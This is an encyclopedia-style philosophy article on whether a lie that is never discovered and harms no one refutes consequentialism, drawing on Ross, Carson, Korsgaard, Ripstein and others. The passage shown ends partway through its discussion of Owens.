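# The undetected lie objection to consequentialist accounts of lying

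## The case of a lie that is never discovered and harms no one

The undetected lie objection is an argument against consequentialism, the family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Consequentialists usually explain why lying is wrong by its effects, such as hurt feelings, bad decisions and lost trust. The objection concerns a lie that has none of these effects. If telling it still wrongs the hearer, then bad effects cannot be the whole explanation of why lying is wrong. The argument goes back to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who developed it in the 1930s, mostly with examples about promises.

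Suppose Mara abandoned a novel years ago and gave the manuscript to her brother, Tom. Near the end of her life, she asks whether he ever read it. He never did, but he tells her that he read all of it. No decision of hers depends on the answer, nobody else hears it, and she dies without learning the truth.

### What the stipulations shut out

Each detail of the story rules out a particular reply. Mara never finds out, so she never feels betrayed or trusts Tom less, and the most familiar consequentialist objection to lying to one's sister does not apply. Tom also tells nobody afterwards and leaves no evidence for a relative to find.

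The lie does Mara no harm in any other way. Thomas Carson holds that deception generally harms people because they cannot pursue their ends effectively when they act on false beliefs (quoted in James Edwin Mahon's review of Carson's *Lying and Deception* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Mara doesn't act on her belief that Tom read the novel to the end, either by taking it up again or by sending it to a publisher. But this stipulation can only rule out harms that show up in Mara's experience or choices, because a storyteller can't stipulate what counts as a harm. Some philosophers think that a false belief about one's own brother makes a life go worse even if it never changes anything the person feels or does, and they would say that the lie harms Mara.

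The lie does not affect anyone else either. According to Stokke, in *Paternalistic Lying and Deception*, John Stuart Mill thought that lying tends to make the liar less honest and to undermine trust in others. But a lie that no third person ever hears about cannot weaken anyone's general confidence in what people say.

That leaves Mill's worry about the liar. Carson also discusses a harmless lie, in which someone lies about their age to a stranger on a train. Carson finds it hard to see how this could hurt the stranger or anyone else, but adds that it is likely to make the liar less honest. Mahon observes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that, on Carson's treatment, the lie matters morally only because of this harm. The last stipulation is therefore that the lie doesn't change how Tom speaks or acts later, and doesn't keep him awake.

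Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, describes a similar case about promising. Two strangers, Alyssa and Brendan, are on a plane that has been stuck on the tarmac for hours, and Alyssa promises Brendan that she will post a one-star review of the airline. He will never know whether she does. Nobody overheard, one more bad review won't change the airline's rating, and Alyssa already breaks casual promises so readily that breaking another will not make her any less reliable. Writing the review would take a few minutes and irritate her a little, so keeping the promise makes things very slightly worse overall. Liberman still thinks that Alyssa has at least a weak obligation to write it. Tom's case works whether he resembles Alyssa in this respect or is so firmly honest that one lapse has no lasting effect on him.

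Whether a lie is detected is a separate question from whether it does harm. A financial adviser who hides losses can leave clients poorer for life without any of them learning why. If an uncle falsely claims to have danced with a film star, and his family catches him out and laughs about it, the lie is detected but harms nobody. Any consequentialist will condemn the adviser's lie, so the objection needs a lie that is both undetected and harmless. Stokke notes that whether a purely harmless lie is possible depends on one's view of how far lying involves harm.

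### Lying and deceiving

A lie is an assertion the speaker believes to be false, normally made so that the hearer will believe it. The traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) is similar, but it always requires the intention to be believed. Some philosophers think a person can lie without that intention. Deception means causing a false belief, usually on purpose, by a lie or by other means.

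Lying is different from deceiving. Tom lies as soon as he speaks, but he deceives Mara only because she believes him. Had she seen through him, he would have lied without deceiving her. Had he merely left the manuscript on his desk with a bookmark near the last page, he might have deceived her without lying. The difference matters for any account that says lying is wrong because of the false belief it causes, since a lie that Mara disbelieved would not have caused one.

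### The theory under attack

The main target is act-consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. Its classic defenders, Jeremy Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick, combined it with hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. A hedonist compares how Mara and everyone else felt for the rest of their lives with how they would have felt if Tom had been honest.

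Other consequentialists are pluralists, who recognize more than one kind of good. G. E. Moore's well-known "ideal utilitarianism" counts beauty and knowledge as good alongside pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that opponents often charge classical utilitarians with being unable to account for a duty not to lie when no pain results and no pleasure is lost, and that a pluralist can answer that false belief is bad in itself. On such a theory, Mara's false belief about Tom counts against the lie even if it never hurt her.

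Consequentialists also disagree about which consequences matter. Suppose someone buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the bus crashes. If actual consequences decide, buying the ticket was wrong, though blameless. Those who find that absurd can look instead to foreseeable or likely consequences. One way to do so is to use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 500 units of good then counts the same as a certain loss of 5. If actual consequences decide whether Tom's lie was wrong, the objection only needs Mara never to have found out, but if expected value decides, the answer depends on how big the risk was when he spoke. For the objection to work against both views, the critic has to add that Tom knew, or had overwhelming reason to believe, that nothing would come of the lie.

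Most consequentialists offer their principle as a criterion of rightness, an account of what makes acts right, rather than as a decision procedure to use before acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to investing, where total return is what makes an investment good, but the sensible way to pursue it may be to buy an index fund. A consequentialist can therefore consistently tell Tom never to weigh up lies one by one. That advice doesn't answer the objection, which is about the criterion, and so about whether Tom's lie was wrong and what made it wrong if it was, however he should have gone about deciding.

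### Equal results, and ten units more

The case comes in two versions. In the equal version, Mara would not have minded an honest answer, and everything afterwards would have gone exactly as well. Neither answer has better consequences, so act-consequentialism permits both and gives Tom no reason to prefer the honest one.

In the ten-unit version, the lie leaves Mara a little more pleased for a little while, so it produces 10 more units of good than honesty would have. Act-consequentialism now requires the lie, and Tom would have acted wrongly by telling the truth. Carson (2018) writes in *Lying and Ethics* that, for act-utilitarians, lying is right whenever its consequences are at least as good as those of not lying, a rule that covers both versions.

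The critic needs to assume less in the equal version than in the ten-unit version. Ross used the name "prima facie duty" for a moral consideration that always counts for or against an act but that other considerations can outweigh; philosophers now often write "pro tanto". If there is such a duty not to lie, no consideration opposes it in the equal version, so the lie is wrong. Ross reasons similarly in *What Makes Right Actions Right*, where he treats a promise as binding when keeping it and helping someone else would do equal good. In the ten-unit version, the critic must also claim that the duty outweighs a small benefit.

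It is hard to say how small the gain from the lie should be. Liberman points out the same difficulty for promises. If the gain from breaking a promise is tiny, it isn't obvious that breaking it does more good, and if the gain is large, even non-consequentialists may think one should break it. Ten units of good is supposed to fall somewhere between, but nobody has a feel for how much good that is, so intuitions about the ten-unit version deserve less confidence.

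A critic can concede that the ten units justify the lie and still object. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard observes that people who tell justified lies often feel guilty towards the hearer and may want to apologise once the need for the lie has passed. Korsgaard argues that if only consequences matter, a consequentialist has to dismiss those feelings as irrational, perhaps as a leftover of moral training. Dismissing them may be correct, but having to do so counts against consequentialism, at least for anyone who thinks Tom owes Mara something.

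### Acting wrongly and wronging Mara

To say that Tom wronged Mara is to say that he violated a duty he owed to her in particular, and not only that he did something he shouldn't have. Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, connects wronging someone to what that person may then demand, such as an explanation, an apology or compensation. Mara never demands any of these because she never learns of the lie, but the critic claims that she was still entitled to demand them.

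An example of Korsgaard's makes that claim easier to accept. Someone steals your voter registration card and votes in your place, for exactly the candidate you would have chosen. The result is the same as if you had voted yourself, and you will still feel that the thief has wronged you. If that feeling is right, there can be harmless wronging, in which one person wrongs another without making that person's life go worse. (You do at least find out about the vote. Mara's case takes that away as well.)

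Consequentialists have their own reasonable account of wronging. Mark Nelson argued that utilitarianism recognises offences against overall utility but never offences against individual victims. In reply, Chappell's *Wronging for Utilitarians* (2015) proposes that utilitarians treat each person's welfare as a distinct good. On this view, an agent who gives too little weight to Bob's interests and harms him without justification wrongs Bob in particular.

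This seems a good answer to Nelson, but it makes wronging depend on harm. Tom by stipulation does Mara no harm, so on Chappell's account he does not wrong her. Chappell adds that a critic who insists on a distinctively deontological wrong, one that does not come down to harm or withheld benefit, begs the question against the utilitarian. The undetected lie is meant to give a reason for believing in such wrongs, because many people judge it wrong before they have any theory of why. The case does not settle what the wrong would consist in. Besides bad consequences, Millum lists breach of trust and interference with autonomy as the explanations that contemporary philosophers give.

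### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. Tom's lie leaves nobody worse off than any alternative open to him would have.
2. If an act leaves nobody worse off than an alternative would have, the alternative does not have better consequences.
3. If act-consequentialism is true, an act is wrong only if some available alternative has better consequences.
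4. Tom's lie is wrong, because it wrongs Mara.
5. Therefore act-consequentialism is false.

The argument is valid, so an act-consequentialist has to reject a premise. Some reject premise 1, at least for any lie that a real person could tell, because there is always some chance that the truth comes out, which leaves the hearer worse off in expectation. Others reject it because they argue that lying changes the liar's character. Both replies dispute the stipulations of the case. A philosopher who counts a false belief as a harm in itself can accept every stipulated fact about what Mara felt and did and still reject premise 1.

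Anyone who thinks an outcome can be worse without being worse for anybody would reject premise 2. They might hold that the lie itself, or the interference with Mara's autonomy (her capacity to direct her own beliefs and choices), makes the outcome worse even if it harms no one. Someone who regards the interference as a harm to Mara would instead reject premise 1.

The critic can answer every reply that finds a hidden harm in the lie by supposing that the lie also gives Mara enough extra pleasure to offset that harm, so that the totals are equal again, or 10 units apart. This makes the case less simple, because the lie now does some harm and some compensating good, and fewer people may be sure that it is wrong.

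Premise 3 follows from the definition of act-consequentialism, and nobody disputes it. Rule-consequentialists instead hold that an act is wrong if it violates the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. They can accept all five steps and still condemn Tom's lie because it breaks such a rule, so the critic needs a separate argument against them.

Some act-consequentialists reject the remaining premise, premise 4, and say that Tom did nothing wrong. They must then explain why so many people think he did. The usual explanation is that a habit of honesty is worth having, and that people with the habit will recoil even from the rare lie that does no harm.

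## Ross's argument, from promises to lies

Ross set out his argument in *The Right and the Good* (1930) and returned to it in *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), after a critic attacked it. Both discussions are mainly about promises, and he gives lying only a few lines. The objection about Tom and Mara therefore depends on a step from promises to lies that he hardly defended.

### The theory Ross attacked

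Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, argued against the ideal utilitarianism of Moore and Hastings Rashdall, who held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Hedonistic utilitarians agree, and disagree only about which things are good. Ross didn't need to settle that disagreement, because both theories fail if producing the most good isn't what makes acts right.

Ross complained that Moore's theory leaves out most of what connects one person to another. On that theory, other people matter to your choices only as "possible beneficiaries". Ross agreed that they are possible beneficiaries, but someone may also be your creditor, your child, your friend or a person to whom you have made a promise, and he thought that each of these relations gives rise to its own prima facie duty. He also thought that people usually keep a promise because they made it, and seldom ask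 whether keeping it will have the best results.

In many everyday cases the two views give the same verdict, so those cases can't show which view is right. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you could help the victims of an accident. Everyone agrees that you should help. A utilitarian says this is because helping does more good. Ross says it is because your duty to relieve distress is more pressing here than your duty to keep the promise. To tell the views apart, he needed a case in which breaking the promise does only slightly more good than keeping it.

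### A thousand units against a thousand and one

Suppose that keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would give 1,001 units to B, to whom you have promised nothing. All the other consequences are equally good. An ideal utilitarian has to say that you should break the promise. Ross thinks that you shouldn't, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. He gives the same answer when the choice is between giving A the 1,000 units you promised and giving A a different benefit worth 1,001. This second case rules out the explanation that the promise only seems binding because it would be unfair to pass A over for B.

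In a 2005 article that Liberman quotes, Thomas Carson complained that nobody can judge consequences this precisely, and asked for concrete examples instead. Ross had an answer to part of this complaint, because he assumed that goodness comes in definite amounts but not that anyone can measure them. The figures are part of what he asks the reader to suppose. That makes the example coherent, though it doesn't show that anyone's reaction to it is reliable.

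A utilitarian can reply that the other consequences are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in one another and breaking it weakens that trust. Let x be the good done by strengthening trust and y the harm done by weakening it. Keeping the promise then produces 1,000 + x units of good, and breaking it produces 1,001 − y. Keeping it is better whenever x + y is greater than 1, which requires only a small effect on trust.

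Ross answers by raising the benefit to B to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z can be as small as you like. After y is subtracted for the damage to trust, breaking the promise still produces 1,000 + x + z, which is z more than keeping it would.

| | Keeping the promise | Breaking the promise | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other effects equal | 1,000 | 1,001 | Breaking, by 1 |
| Effects on trust added | 1,000 + x | 1,001 − y | Keeping, if x + y is more than 1 |
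| Benefit to B raised | 1,000 + x | 1,000 + x + z | Breaking, by z |

If x is 30 and y is 50, for instance, B must gain 1,081 units for breaking the promise to produce one unit more than keeping it, 1,031 rather than 1,030.

Ross can always raise B's benefit above x + y, as long as the side effects are finite. A utilitarian can avoid this only by saying that no benefit could make up for the damage a broken promise does to trust. But then it would be wrong to break a promise even to help the victims of an accident, and utilitarians agree with Ross that it isn't. Adding the promisee's disappointment to y doesn't help the utilitarian either, because Ross can raise B's benefit again.

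The example gets less clear as x and y grow. If they add up to 500, B gains more than 1,500 units from the broken promise, while A would have gained 1,000 from the kept one, and a reader may well feel that this difference justifies breaking it. Ross's judgement is about the totals, which still differ only by z, but it is hard to react to the totals without also reacting to the size of B's benefit.

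### Promises that nobody else knows about

In other cases Ross removes the side effects instead of outweighing them. In a very short example from the 1930 chapter, two men are dying together, alone, and one has promised to do something for the other before he dies. Keeping or breaking the promise can't affect anyone's general confidence in promises. Ross asks whether the duty therefore disappears, and suspects that anyone who says so hasn't thought about what a promise is. The case removes the effect on the public but not the effect on the other man, who may live long enough to notice that the promise was broken.

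Ross (1939), in *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, described a case without that gap. He was replying to W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, an ideal utilitarian who had defended promise-keeping partly by its effects on public confidence. A is dying and entrusts his property to B because B promises to give it to C. C knows nothing about A's wishes or the promise, so C expects nothing and can't be disappointed. B doesn't believe in an afterlife, or at least believes that the dead know nothing of what happens to the living, so as far as B can tell, A won't benefit if B keeps the promise or mind if B breaks it. The arrangement was private, so public trust will suffer only if B tells someone, which he is unlikely to do if he breaks his word.

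On Pickard-Cambridge's view, B should simply give the property to whoever would make the best use of it, even if that is some fourth person, D, and should keep it if that person is B himself. Ross calls this an "outrageous breach of trust" and adds that if B worries about what the act would do to his character, it is because he already finds it detestable.

Ross denies that we feel bound to the dead only because we half imagine them watching. He says we would think the same about a promise to someone so far away that he will probably never learn whether we kept it. That case is very close to an undetected lie, but both it and the property case differ from Tom's lie because somebody may lose something. In the property case, C goes without property that C would otherwise have had, and a reader who finds B's conduct outrageous may be reacting partly to that loss, even though D gains more.

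The property case may also cause trouble for Ross himself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). In the 1930 book he wrote that when we think a promise binds us, we think keeping it will bring some pleasure or satisfaction to the person we promised. A is dead, so keeping the promise can't bring him either. Ross could say instead that keeping a promise has to benefit somebody, such as C. But suppose A had asked to be buried with his wife, and that this would do nobody any good. Ross would have to say there was no reason to do it, unless satisfying A's wish is itself a benefit. The encyclopedia therefore doesn't regard the case as a decisive objection to ideal utilitarianism.

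### How much a promise adds

Pickard-Cambridge also objected that if making a promise created the duty to keep it, every promise should bind equally. Yet everyone thinks that a promise to come to a dinner party is more binding than a promise to drop in at an open house. Ross could have said that both promises create the same fixed duty, and that the dinner guest has a separate duty not to leave the host with an empty chair. He rejected this because he thought we feel a single responsibility to the host, which can be stronger or weaker.

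Ross suggested that the strength of the duty to keep a promise is something like the product of two factors: how much the promised service matters to the person receiving it, and how and when the promise was made. An explicit or recent promise binds more than a casual or old one. In his terms, a promised benefit is n times as binding as an identical benefit you haven't promised, where n is always greater than 1 and is much greater when the promise is very explicit. On his view, you should therefore keep a promise unless the alternative would do more than n times as much good.

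In the original example, B's benefit is 1.001 times as large as A's, so you should keep the promise even if n is only 1.01. If n is 2, B would have to gain more than 2,000 units before you could break it. Ross admits that nobody can give n a very definite value, but thinks most people agree that it is large enough to settle cases where the two benefits are close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that his account of what makes some promises stronger helps the ideal utilitarian, who already considers how much is at stake and how disappointed the promisee would be. But his account doesn't explain why n is greater than 1 when both of those are equal, which is what Ross and the utilitarians disagree about.

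### From promises to lies

Although nobody in the story of Tom and Mara makes a promise out loud, Ross thinks Tom makes one implicitly. In 1930 he includes, among duties that rest on a promise, those that come from the "implicit undertaking not to tell lies" that people seem to give when they enter into conversation or write a book presented as history.

Ross's 1939 chapter argues from how language works that a lie is always a breach of promise. Apart from a few words that imitate sounds, no word has any natural connection with what it stands for. The noise "John is dead" could just as well have meant that John is alive. A hearer learns something from it only because there is a general convention that people won't use words with an unusual meaning without giving notice. Ross treats this convention as an implicit promise, which you break if you say that John is dead when you think he is alive.

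This argument has a gap, because liars normally use words in their usual meaning. Tom deceives Mara because "I read all of it" means what she takes it to mean, so he keeps to the convention about meanings. If he breaks anything, it is a further understanding that people say what they believe. Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Why Lying is a Greater Wrong than Trickery*, comes closer to what Ross needs. He suggests that we make a promise every time we speak, and so virtually guarantee that our words are true. Carson builds a similar promise into the definition of lying. Mahon explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that Carson's liar "warrants" a statement, which means he promises or guarantees, explicitly or implicitly, that it is true.

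Ross can't base his argument only on the fact that hearers expect the truth, as one of his own examples shows. A foreigner who claims to understand English perfectly misunderstands an idiom and thinks you have promised to do something. If you don't do it, he will be just as disappointed as if you had promised. You might do it out of kindness, but Ross says you wouldn't feel bound as you would by a promise. So an expectation doesn't amount to a promise, even when someone is relying on it. The speaker must have done something that counts as giving their word, and Ross has to say that entering into conversation is enough. He thinks it self-evident that promises bind. But the claim that every conversation involves a promise is about what people are doing when they talk, and it is much easier to doubt.

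If Ross is right about conversation, the arguments about promises also apply to Tom. It doesn't matter that Mara will never find out, just as it doesn't matter that A is dead. But in the equal version of the case, an honest answer doesn't benefit Mara, so if we also apply the multiplier n, the product is zero. Ross's wording allows a reply, because the factor he mentions is the value of the service in the promisee's own eyes. Mara may want a true answer from her brother even though it wouldn't make her life go any better, and that would give his undertaking some weight.

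On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Ross rests the duty not to lie on non-maleficence, the duty not to injure others, as well as on fidelity to an implied promise. The entry quotes his remark that telling a lie is prima facie a "positive injury" to another person. But Tom's lie does no harm by stipulation, so non-maleficence doesn't count against it unless being lied to is an injury in itself. The case against Tom therefore rests almost entirely on the implied promise.

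A promise to speak truthfully may also not cover other kinds of deception. If Tom had said nothing and left a bookmark near the end of the manuscript, it isn't obvious that he would have broken any promise. Ellin thinks the promise to speak truthfully matters more than a promise not to deceive, because no society could exist without speech, while a society whose members tricked each other could exist but wouldn't be decent. Carson concluded from Ross's silence about deception that Ross didn't think it prima facie wrong. Mahon replies in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that the silence doesn't show this.

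### Carson's version

Carson's *Lying and Deception* (2010) modifies Ross's arguments about promise-keeping so that they apply to lying, which avoids the question of implied promises. An honest answer replaces the kept promise, and a lie replaces the broken one. Suppose that honesty would produce 1,000 units of good and the lie 1,001. If someone objects that honesty also strengthens trust by x and the lie weakens it by y, the immediate benefit of the lie can be raised to 1,000 + x + y + z. The lie then produces z more good overall, and an act-utilitarian has to recommend it.

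The arithmetic illustrates a more general complaint that Carson makes in the conclusion to a chapter on act-utilitarianism, posted on the blog the Page 99 Test. Carson accepts that act-utilitarians can defend a strong presumption against lying, because lies so often do harm. But they have to treat lying as morally neutral, other things equal, so the fact that an act is a lie is not in itself a reason against it. Carson contrasts this with the view of the philosopher William Frankena, who thought that some kinds of action, including killing people and lying to them, are intrinsically wrong even though no rule against them is absolute. Carson credits Ross with the classic statement of the argument.

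This version relies on the direct judgement that one extra unit of good doesn't justify a lie. It is simpler than Ross's version but easier to resist, because it gives no further reason to anyone who doesn't share that judgement. Ross at least offers a reason why the lie would be wrong, namely that it breaks a promise. According to Mahon in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carson holds that such arguments from intuition end in a "dialectical impasse", because reasonable people disagree about lying.

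### Strangers, enemies and unwilling speakers

Ross's explanation, that lying is wrong because it breaks an undertaking, can be tested. It implies that a harmless lie is not wrong when there is no undertaking to break.

McNaughton (1996) explains in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?* that Ross derives the duty not to lie from two more basic duties, fidelity and non-maleficence, either of which may be missing in a particular case. Someone who lies habitually has in effect refused to be bound by the implied promise to tell the truth, and so has released other people from it. A traveller in a strange society, who knows nothing of its customs and can't even tell whether its people are friendly, has no understanding with them yet. Ross thought that much of the duty's strength came from the implied promise, so the duty is much weaker in these cases.

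The two passengers in Carson's train example are ordinary strangers, but they share a language and a set of customs, and Ross would say that by starting to talk, they undertook not to lie. For him, the undertaking depends on a shared understanding, which people can have without having met before.

What you owe an enemy depends largely on who broke the understanding that you would tell each other the truth. Ross considers a rich miser who pretends to be poor and gets you to promise him £100 in six months. You then discover the fraud. Ross tentatively suggests that you needn't pay, because you made the promise in a conversation under an "implied contract" to tell the truth, and the miser broke it. An enemy who has been lying to you would likewise have little ground for complaint if you lied back. But Ross doesn't seem to think that every enemy loses all claim to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia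 of Philosophy reports that he would allow a lie to a would-be murderer who asks where your friend is, because the benefit far outweighs what counts against lying. If you no longer owed him the truth, much less would count against the lie.

The miser case also raises the question of what the contract covers. It can't require people to tell the whole truth, since someone selling a car needn't tell the buyer everything about it. But it does rule out the miser's fraud, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that an ideal utilitarian can best explain why, by saying that people are generally better off if it does. That would be awkward for Ross, because even if Tom's undertaking binds him whatever the consequences of breaking it, what he undertook to do may itself depend on consequences.

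People who speak only because someone forces them to are the hardest to fit into Ross's account. A person who answers a question at gunpoint hasn't entered the conversation in a way that resembles making a promise, and most people don't think promises made at gunpoint are binding anyway. Carson's first definition of lying has the strange result, which Carson himself pointed out, that a speaker under compulsion can't warrant the truth of anything and so can't lie. Ross could say more naturally that the speaker lies but breaks no promise, though he would then have to withdraw his 1939 claim that every lie is a breach of promise. That claim was already hard to square with what he had said in 1930 about habitual liars and strange societies.

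When the speaker has given no undertaking to tell the truth and the lie does no harm, there is no duty not to lie. McNaughton's example is the card game Cheat, in which the players have to lie. A parent who lies to their children during the game does nothing even slightly wrong, because everyone has agreed to the lies and nobody is hurt. McNaughton thinks Ross can accept this. The fact that something is a lie can make it wrong on one occasion and be no reason against it on another, depending on whether it breaks a promise or does harm.

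It follows that Ross can't say that every harmless, undetected lie is wrong. But the objection to consequentialism requires only that one such lie be wrong, and Tom's is a good candidate. Mara asks Tom, her brother, a sincere question, he answers freely, they aren't playing a game, and she has done nothing to release him from telling the truth. If people ever give an undertaking just by talking to each other, Tom gave one to Mara.

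### How much the argument proves

Since the duty Ross defends is only prima facie, he could accept that a big enough gain for Mara would justify Tom's lie, and could even leave open whether ten units is enough. But he denies that even the smallest gain would be enough. MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, asks how anyone could rank duties except by a consequentialist principle. Ross offers no principle, and instead compares judging what to do with judging how beautiful a poem is, where we take account of its merits and defects but can't deduce the answer from them. Pickard-Cambridge thought this made the theory impossible to argue with. Ross replied that utilitarians have to weigh things too, such as the good an act does to one person against the harm it does to another, and that a theory isn't true just because it is easier to apply.

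People often read Ross's example of the 1,001 units as a direct refutation of utilitarianism, but Liberman argues that it is better understood as an argument that utilitarianism isn't self-evident. Moore had claimed that we can see immediately, without proof, that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. If that were so, nobody would hesitate to break the promise for one extra unit, but people do. On this reading, the argument works against Moore, but consequentialists can accept all of it if they never claimed their theory was self-evident and have some other argument for it.

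Ross wanted to show more than that. Towards the end of *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, he writes that special obligations that hold regardless of consequences would already be a "considerable breach in the utilitarian walls". He also predicts that most people, if they reflect, will be unable to accept utilitarianism as self-evident "or even as true", because they can't give up the belief that promises bind independently of the good they do. But he doesn't think he can prove this belief to someone who lacks it, and can only ask them to think again. To apply his argument to lying, the reader must also believe that Tom made Mara a promise when he answered her question.

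## What could be wrong with a lie that costs its target nothing

On Ross's account, Tom wronged Mara by breaking an undertaking he gave her when he answered. Readers who doubt that conversation involves any such undertaking may still think he wronged her, but they need another explanation. They could say that a lie is wrong just because it is a lie. Korsgaard doubts that many people really believe this, and points out that it makes the weighing of duties mysterious. If there is no reason why lying or killing is wrong, it's hard to see how there could be a reason why killing is worse.

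Most non-consequentialists therefore look for something Tom does to Mara other than making her life worse. It has to be present even though none of her decisions depends on the lie, and it has to explain why Tom wrongs Mara rather than merely acting wrongly.

### Taking the decision out of her hands

Korsgaard's own explanation comes from Kant, who held that we must never treat a person as a mere means to our ends. Suppose a man asks a friend for $50 and promises to repay it next week, knowing that he can't. She thinks she is making a short loan, but he will keep the money indefinitely. Korsgaard thinks he wrongs her because she doesn't get to decide whether to contribute to his real end. He picks his words only for their effect on her. Even if she would have given him the money anyway, or was already planning to offer it, he still wrongs her by not giving her the chance to decide. Similarly,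 the thief who votes with your registration card wrongs you even if he votes for your candidate.

The man's lie can therefore be wrong without leaving his friend any worse off. But she hands over $50 because of it, whereas Mara hands over nothing. It's hard to name any goal of Tom's that Mara contributes to, unless that goal is her own brief pleasure.

Korsgaard also gives a broader description of autonomy that does cover Mara. Respecting people's autonomy means letting their own reason control what they believe as well as what they do. Someone who asks about a matter that concerns her own life has decided that it would be good for her to know, and a person who lies to her overrules that decision. Korsgaard suggests in a note that lies may violate autonomy more deeply than force does, because a liar uses the other person's reason instead of merely ignoring it. Tom's lie works only because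 Mara draws a sensible conclusion from what her brother tells her.

Stokke's chapter on paternalistic lying has a similar case. The police tell a woman that her husband died instantly in a car crash, although they know that his death was slow and horrible. The lie doesn't seem to influence any of her choices, but Stokke suggests that it may still reduce her control of her own life by distorting her view of it. Thomas Hill, whom Stokke quotes, describes autonomy more narrowly, as a right to make one's own decisions about matters that deeply affect one's life, without interference such as manipulation or a distorted view of one's options. Mara has no options for Tom to distort, so he violates her autonomy only if autonomy includes having a true picture of your life even when there is nothing left to decide about it. The loan and stolen vote examples can't settle whether it does, because each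 involves a decision.

Korsgaard argues that the right to decide doesn't depend on good results. Consequentialists usually explain what is wrong with well-meant lies by saying that people are the best judges of their own good, but sometimes they aren't. Suppose a political scientist proved that a panel of experts would choose better rulers than the voters do. If you would hope to find a mistake in the research, then your support for universal suffrage doesn't depend on the voters' expertise. A consequentialist could answer that you are really worried about what the experts would do once nobody could vote them out. That answer doesn't apply to Tom's lie, which we have stipulated has no consequences.

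On the Kantian view, Tom clearly acts wrongly in both versions of the case. Korsgaard says you can't lie to people just to make them feel good, any more than you could use force on them for that purpose. A paternalistic lie is justified only where paternalistic force would be, chiefly when someone has lost the ability to reason or hasn't yet developed it. Many readers will find this too strict because it puts a kind word about an unread novel in the same class as physically restraining an adult for her own good, and few people react to the two in the same way.

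The account also seems to rule out more than lying. Korsgaard holds that when people ask for the truth about their own lives, you may withhold it only if you have evidence that they are incompetent or irrational. On that view, Tom couldn't change the subject either. He might reply that Mara's question is partly about his own life, since how he spends his evenings is his business. Korsgaard isn't convinced that lies told to protect one's privacy are wrong. But Tom is lying to please Mara, not to guard a secret, and Korsgaard thinks that wanting to please someone doesn't excuse a lie.

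### The wrong plane to Pittsburgh

Japa Pallikkathayil (2017) treats deception as a defect in self-guidance. In Pallikkathayil's example, a traveller boards the wrong plane but still lands in Pittsburgh, where he wanted to go. He didn't steer himself there, because he was wrong about which plane he was on. The example separates how well someone's plans turn out from how well that person directs them. The traveller could complain if a stranger had deliberately sent him to the wrong gate, even if he arrived on time.

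Unlike the traveller, Mara doesn't act on her false belief. But Tom's lie may still interfere with her self-guidance, because she asked a question in order to find something out and wrongly thinks that she succeeded. In this respect she does worse than the traveller, who at least gets to Pittsburgh. This seems the most promising way to extend the idea of self-guidance to a lie that has no further effects. However, some consequentialists think that it is bad for people when their aims fail, whether or not they notice, and they could say that Tom harmed Mara by making her inquiry fail. To keep the case harmless, the critic has to say that the wrong lies in Tom's interference and not in the failure of her aim.

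Self-guidance also bears more on deceiving than on lying, since a bookmark left near the end of the manuscript might have misdirected Mara just as badly. Pallikkathayil separates the duty not to lie from the duty not to deceive. That seems right, because a defect in the hearer's self-guidance can't explain what is wrong with a lie that nobody believes. Tom both lies to Mara and deceives her, so she may have two complaints against him, and self-guidance explains only the complaint about deception.

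### A nap in someone else's bed

Arthur Ripstein's best-known example of harmless wronging is about trespass rather than lying. While you are out, Ripstein lets himself into your house with burglary keys that don't damage the locks, and naps in your bed. He brings lint-free, hypoallergenic pyjamas and a hairnet, and he is too light to wear out the mattress. He does you no harm in any ordinary sense, but it still seems obvious that he wrongs you. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, explains that Ripstein uses the case to argue for replacing Mill's harm principle with a principle of sovereignty. On that principle, the intruder wrongs you by taking over a decision about your house that belongs to you.

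If Mara's beliefs are hers to control in the same way, Tom is like the intruder. He puts a belief into her mind without her permission, and it makes no difference that the lie does her no harm.

But people don't control their beliefs as they control their houses. You can't simply decide to believe that your brother read your novel, and other people change your beliefs all day without asking. A stranger who remarks that it has started to rain gives you a new belief whether or not you wanted one, and does you no wrong. If Tom had honestly confused Mara's manuscript with somebody else's, he would have given her the same false belief, and most people wouldn't say that he had wronged her. By contrast, somebody who naps in your bed after mistaking your house for his own has still used your bed without your permission.

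The analogy works better if Tom is a guest rather than a burglar. Mara lets him in when she asks her question, as you might let someone in to read the gas meter. If the meter reader then naps in your bed, you can complain even though you opened the door, because you didn't let him in for that. Mara likewise invited a true answer and got something else. But the wrong then depends mostly on what her question allowed Tom to do, which brings the account close to Ross's view that talking to people commits you to not lying to them. Tom would also need no invitation to leave a bookmark where Mara might see it, so that deception would need a different explanation.

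### An interest in its being wrong

Harmless wrongs are an obvious problem for what David Owens calls the injury hypothesis, the natural idea that you wrong people by acting against their interests. Owens rejects the hypothesis but still connects wrongs with interests. In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), he argues that besides ordinary interests in things like pleasure, knowledge and control over our lives, we have "normative interests" in certain things being wrong, obligatory or blameworthy. On his view, the intruder commits a "bare wronging", one that harms no ordinary interest of yours.

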